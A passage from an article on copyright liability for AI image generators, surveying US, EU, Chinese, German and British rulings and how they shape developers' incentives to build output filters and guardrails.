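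Cox carried songs that its customers had chosen and never produced one itself. A company whose system draws Spider-Man may have to answer a claim of direct infringement, for which an owner doesn't have to prove intent. The ruling also leaves open another kind of secondary liability, for companies that can control an infringement and profit from it. A lower court had already rejected that claim against Cox, so the Supreme Court didn't consider it. Cox therefore gives an American developer strong protection against claims that it helped a user make an infringing picture, but the ruling is almost irrelevant if the developer made the picture itself.

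European regulators have approached prevention more directly. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes how they can show that they meet this requirement. Its copyright chapter deals mainly with training. Companies that sign it agree not to bypass paywalls when collecting material, to exclude websites known for piracy, and to respect machine-readable notices from owners who don't want their work mined.

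They also agree to take "appropriate and proportionate" technical steps to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training material. They must ban infringing uses in their terms, or in the documentation if they publish the model openly, and give copyright owners a contact for complaints. The duty to reduce infringing output applies even when another company builds the product that people use, which is important for image models because developers often license them to others.

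The code is voluntary. OpenAI and Google signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety. It also covers only general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that a text-to-image model counts as one if its training took more than 10^23 calculations, so small research models may fall outside the code. The code also sets no limit on how many unwanted characters a model may produce, so developers whose generators returned protected material for 14% and 49% of the Sony AI prompts could both call their safeguards proportionate.

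The Guangzhou court was more specific, ordering the website to block enough words that ordinary prompts related to Ultraman would not produce a substantially similar picture. The company had blocked some terms after the lawsuit began, but others still worked. The judges gave it credit for this effort when setting damages, but criticised it for not giving owners a way to complain or warning users about infringement. Their standard is more realistic than requiring that Ultraman never appear, because the site doesn't have to stop someone who is determined to get him. But it protects only Ultraman, and the owner had to sue to get that protection.

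### When safeguards help to excuse the training

In the United States, safeguards can also affect the separate question of whether a developer was allowed to copy the training pictures. One of the four fair use factors is how much of a work someone copied. Training normally uses whole pictures, which counts against the developer. But the Copyright Office said in its 2025 report that courts should also consider how much of each work the public eventually receives. It concluded that this factor may count less heavily against a developer that effectively limits what its model can reproduce.

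The same report is less favorable to developers on the market for the original work. The Office argued that generated pictures could harm artists by flooding the market with work in a similar style, even if none of them copies a particular picture, but it acknowledged that courts had little experience with this kind of harm. Filtering out every picture of Mario would not prevent it, since illustrators could still lose commissions to a generator. The report is not binding, although judges may find it persuasive.

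At least one judge has treated a filter as relevant. In one of the two June 2025 decisions that Midjourney cites, authors had sued Anthropic for training on their books. Judge William Alsup noted that Anthropic had put software between its model and its users to keep infringing passages out of the answers. The authors didn't claim that any such passage had reached a user, and Alsup said they would have had a different case if one had. The maker of an image generator that regularly returns Mario would find it harder to rely on this reasoning.

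The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in September 2026 in Thomson Reuters v. Ross, a case that bears only on training. Ross, a start-up, had used short summaries of legal points from Thomson Reuters' database Westlaw to train a rival search tool, and a trial judge had rejected its fair use defence in 2025. The tool answered lawyers' questions by pointing them to judges' opinions, which nobody owns, and didn't show them the summaries. The court therefore didn't have to decide who is responsible when a system gives its user a copy.

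### What developers have reason to build

A developer that follows the Munich ruling has to change what the model memorises, because a filter leaves the copy in the weights. Removing duplicates from the training data would help with widely copied photographs, but not with characters such as Mario. If courts extended the ruling to characters, developers would have to license them or remove pictures of them from the training data, including holiday photographs of people dressed as them.

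The London ruling gives developers much less reason to do either. Unless the Court of Appeal changes it, a company can train a model abroad and distribute the weights in Britain without infringing copyright, as long as the weights don't contain copies. This matters most for models that people download and run without the developer's filters.

If the developer counts as the maker of the picture, it has a strong incentive to fix accidents as well as deliberate misuse. It can't pass the cost to users through its terms of service. But it may also refuse too many requests, and none of these rulings penalises a developer for refusing the cartoonist's request.

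Guardrails can also count against a developer. Smith cited Stability's filters as part of the evidence that the company controlled the model's output. The American claim based on control and profit creates a similar problem, because a company that blocks nudity has shown that it can block some kinds of output. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to build as few guardrails as possible and insist that it only sells a tool.

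That would probably be bad advice for a company that runs its own generator. It chose or adopted the model, operates the servers and charges for the pictures, so it would struggle to look passive with or without a filter. Safeguards would reduce the number of pictures anyone could sue over and may support its fair use defence. The advice makes more sense for someone who only publishes a model for others to run, since Smith accepted that such a developer has less control.

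Developers also have reason to block whatever an owner has complained about. Stability's blocks on particular prompts gave Getty most of what it wanted from its claim about pictures, and no judge ever ruled on that claim. Blocking a few prompts costs very little, but other prompts can still produce the same picture. It also favors owners who can afford to search for infringing prompts and hire lawyers. The otter photographer would not benefit unless he first discovered that a generator was copying him.

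Szpunar's test would be stricter, because a developer would have to show that its measures work. The best evidence would be regular tests on ordinary requests, with published figures for how often the generator produces protected characters and how often it refuses. OpenAI already publishes such figures for violence and sexual content, so it could do the same for copyright. It currently has a reason not to, since a copyright owner could quote the failures in court, but under Szpunar's test a developer with no figures might struggle to prove that its safeguards were effective.
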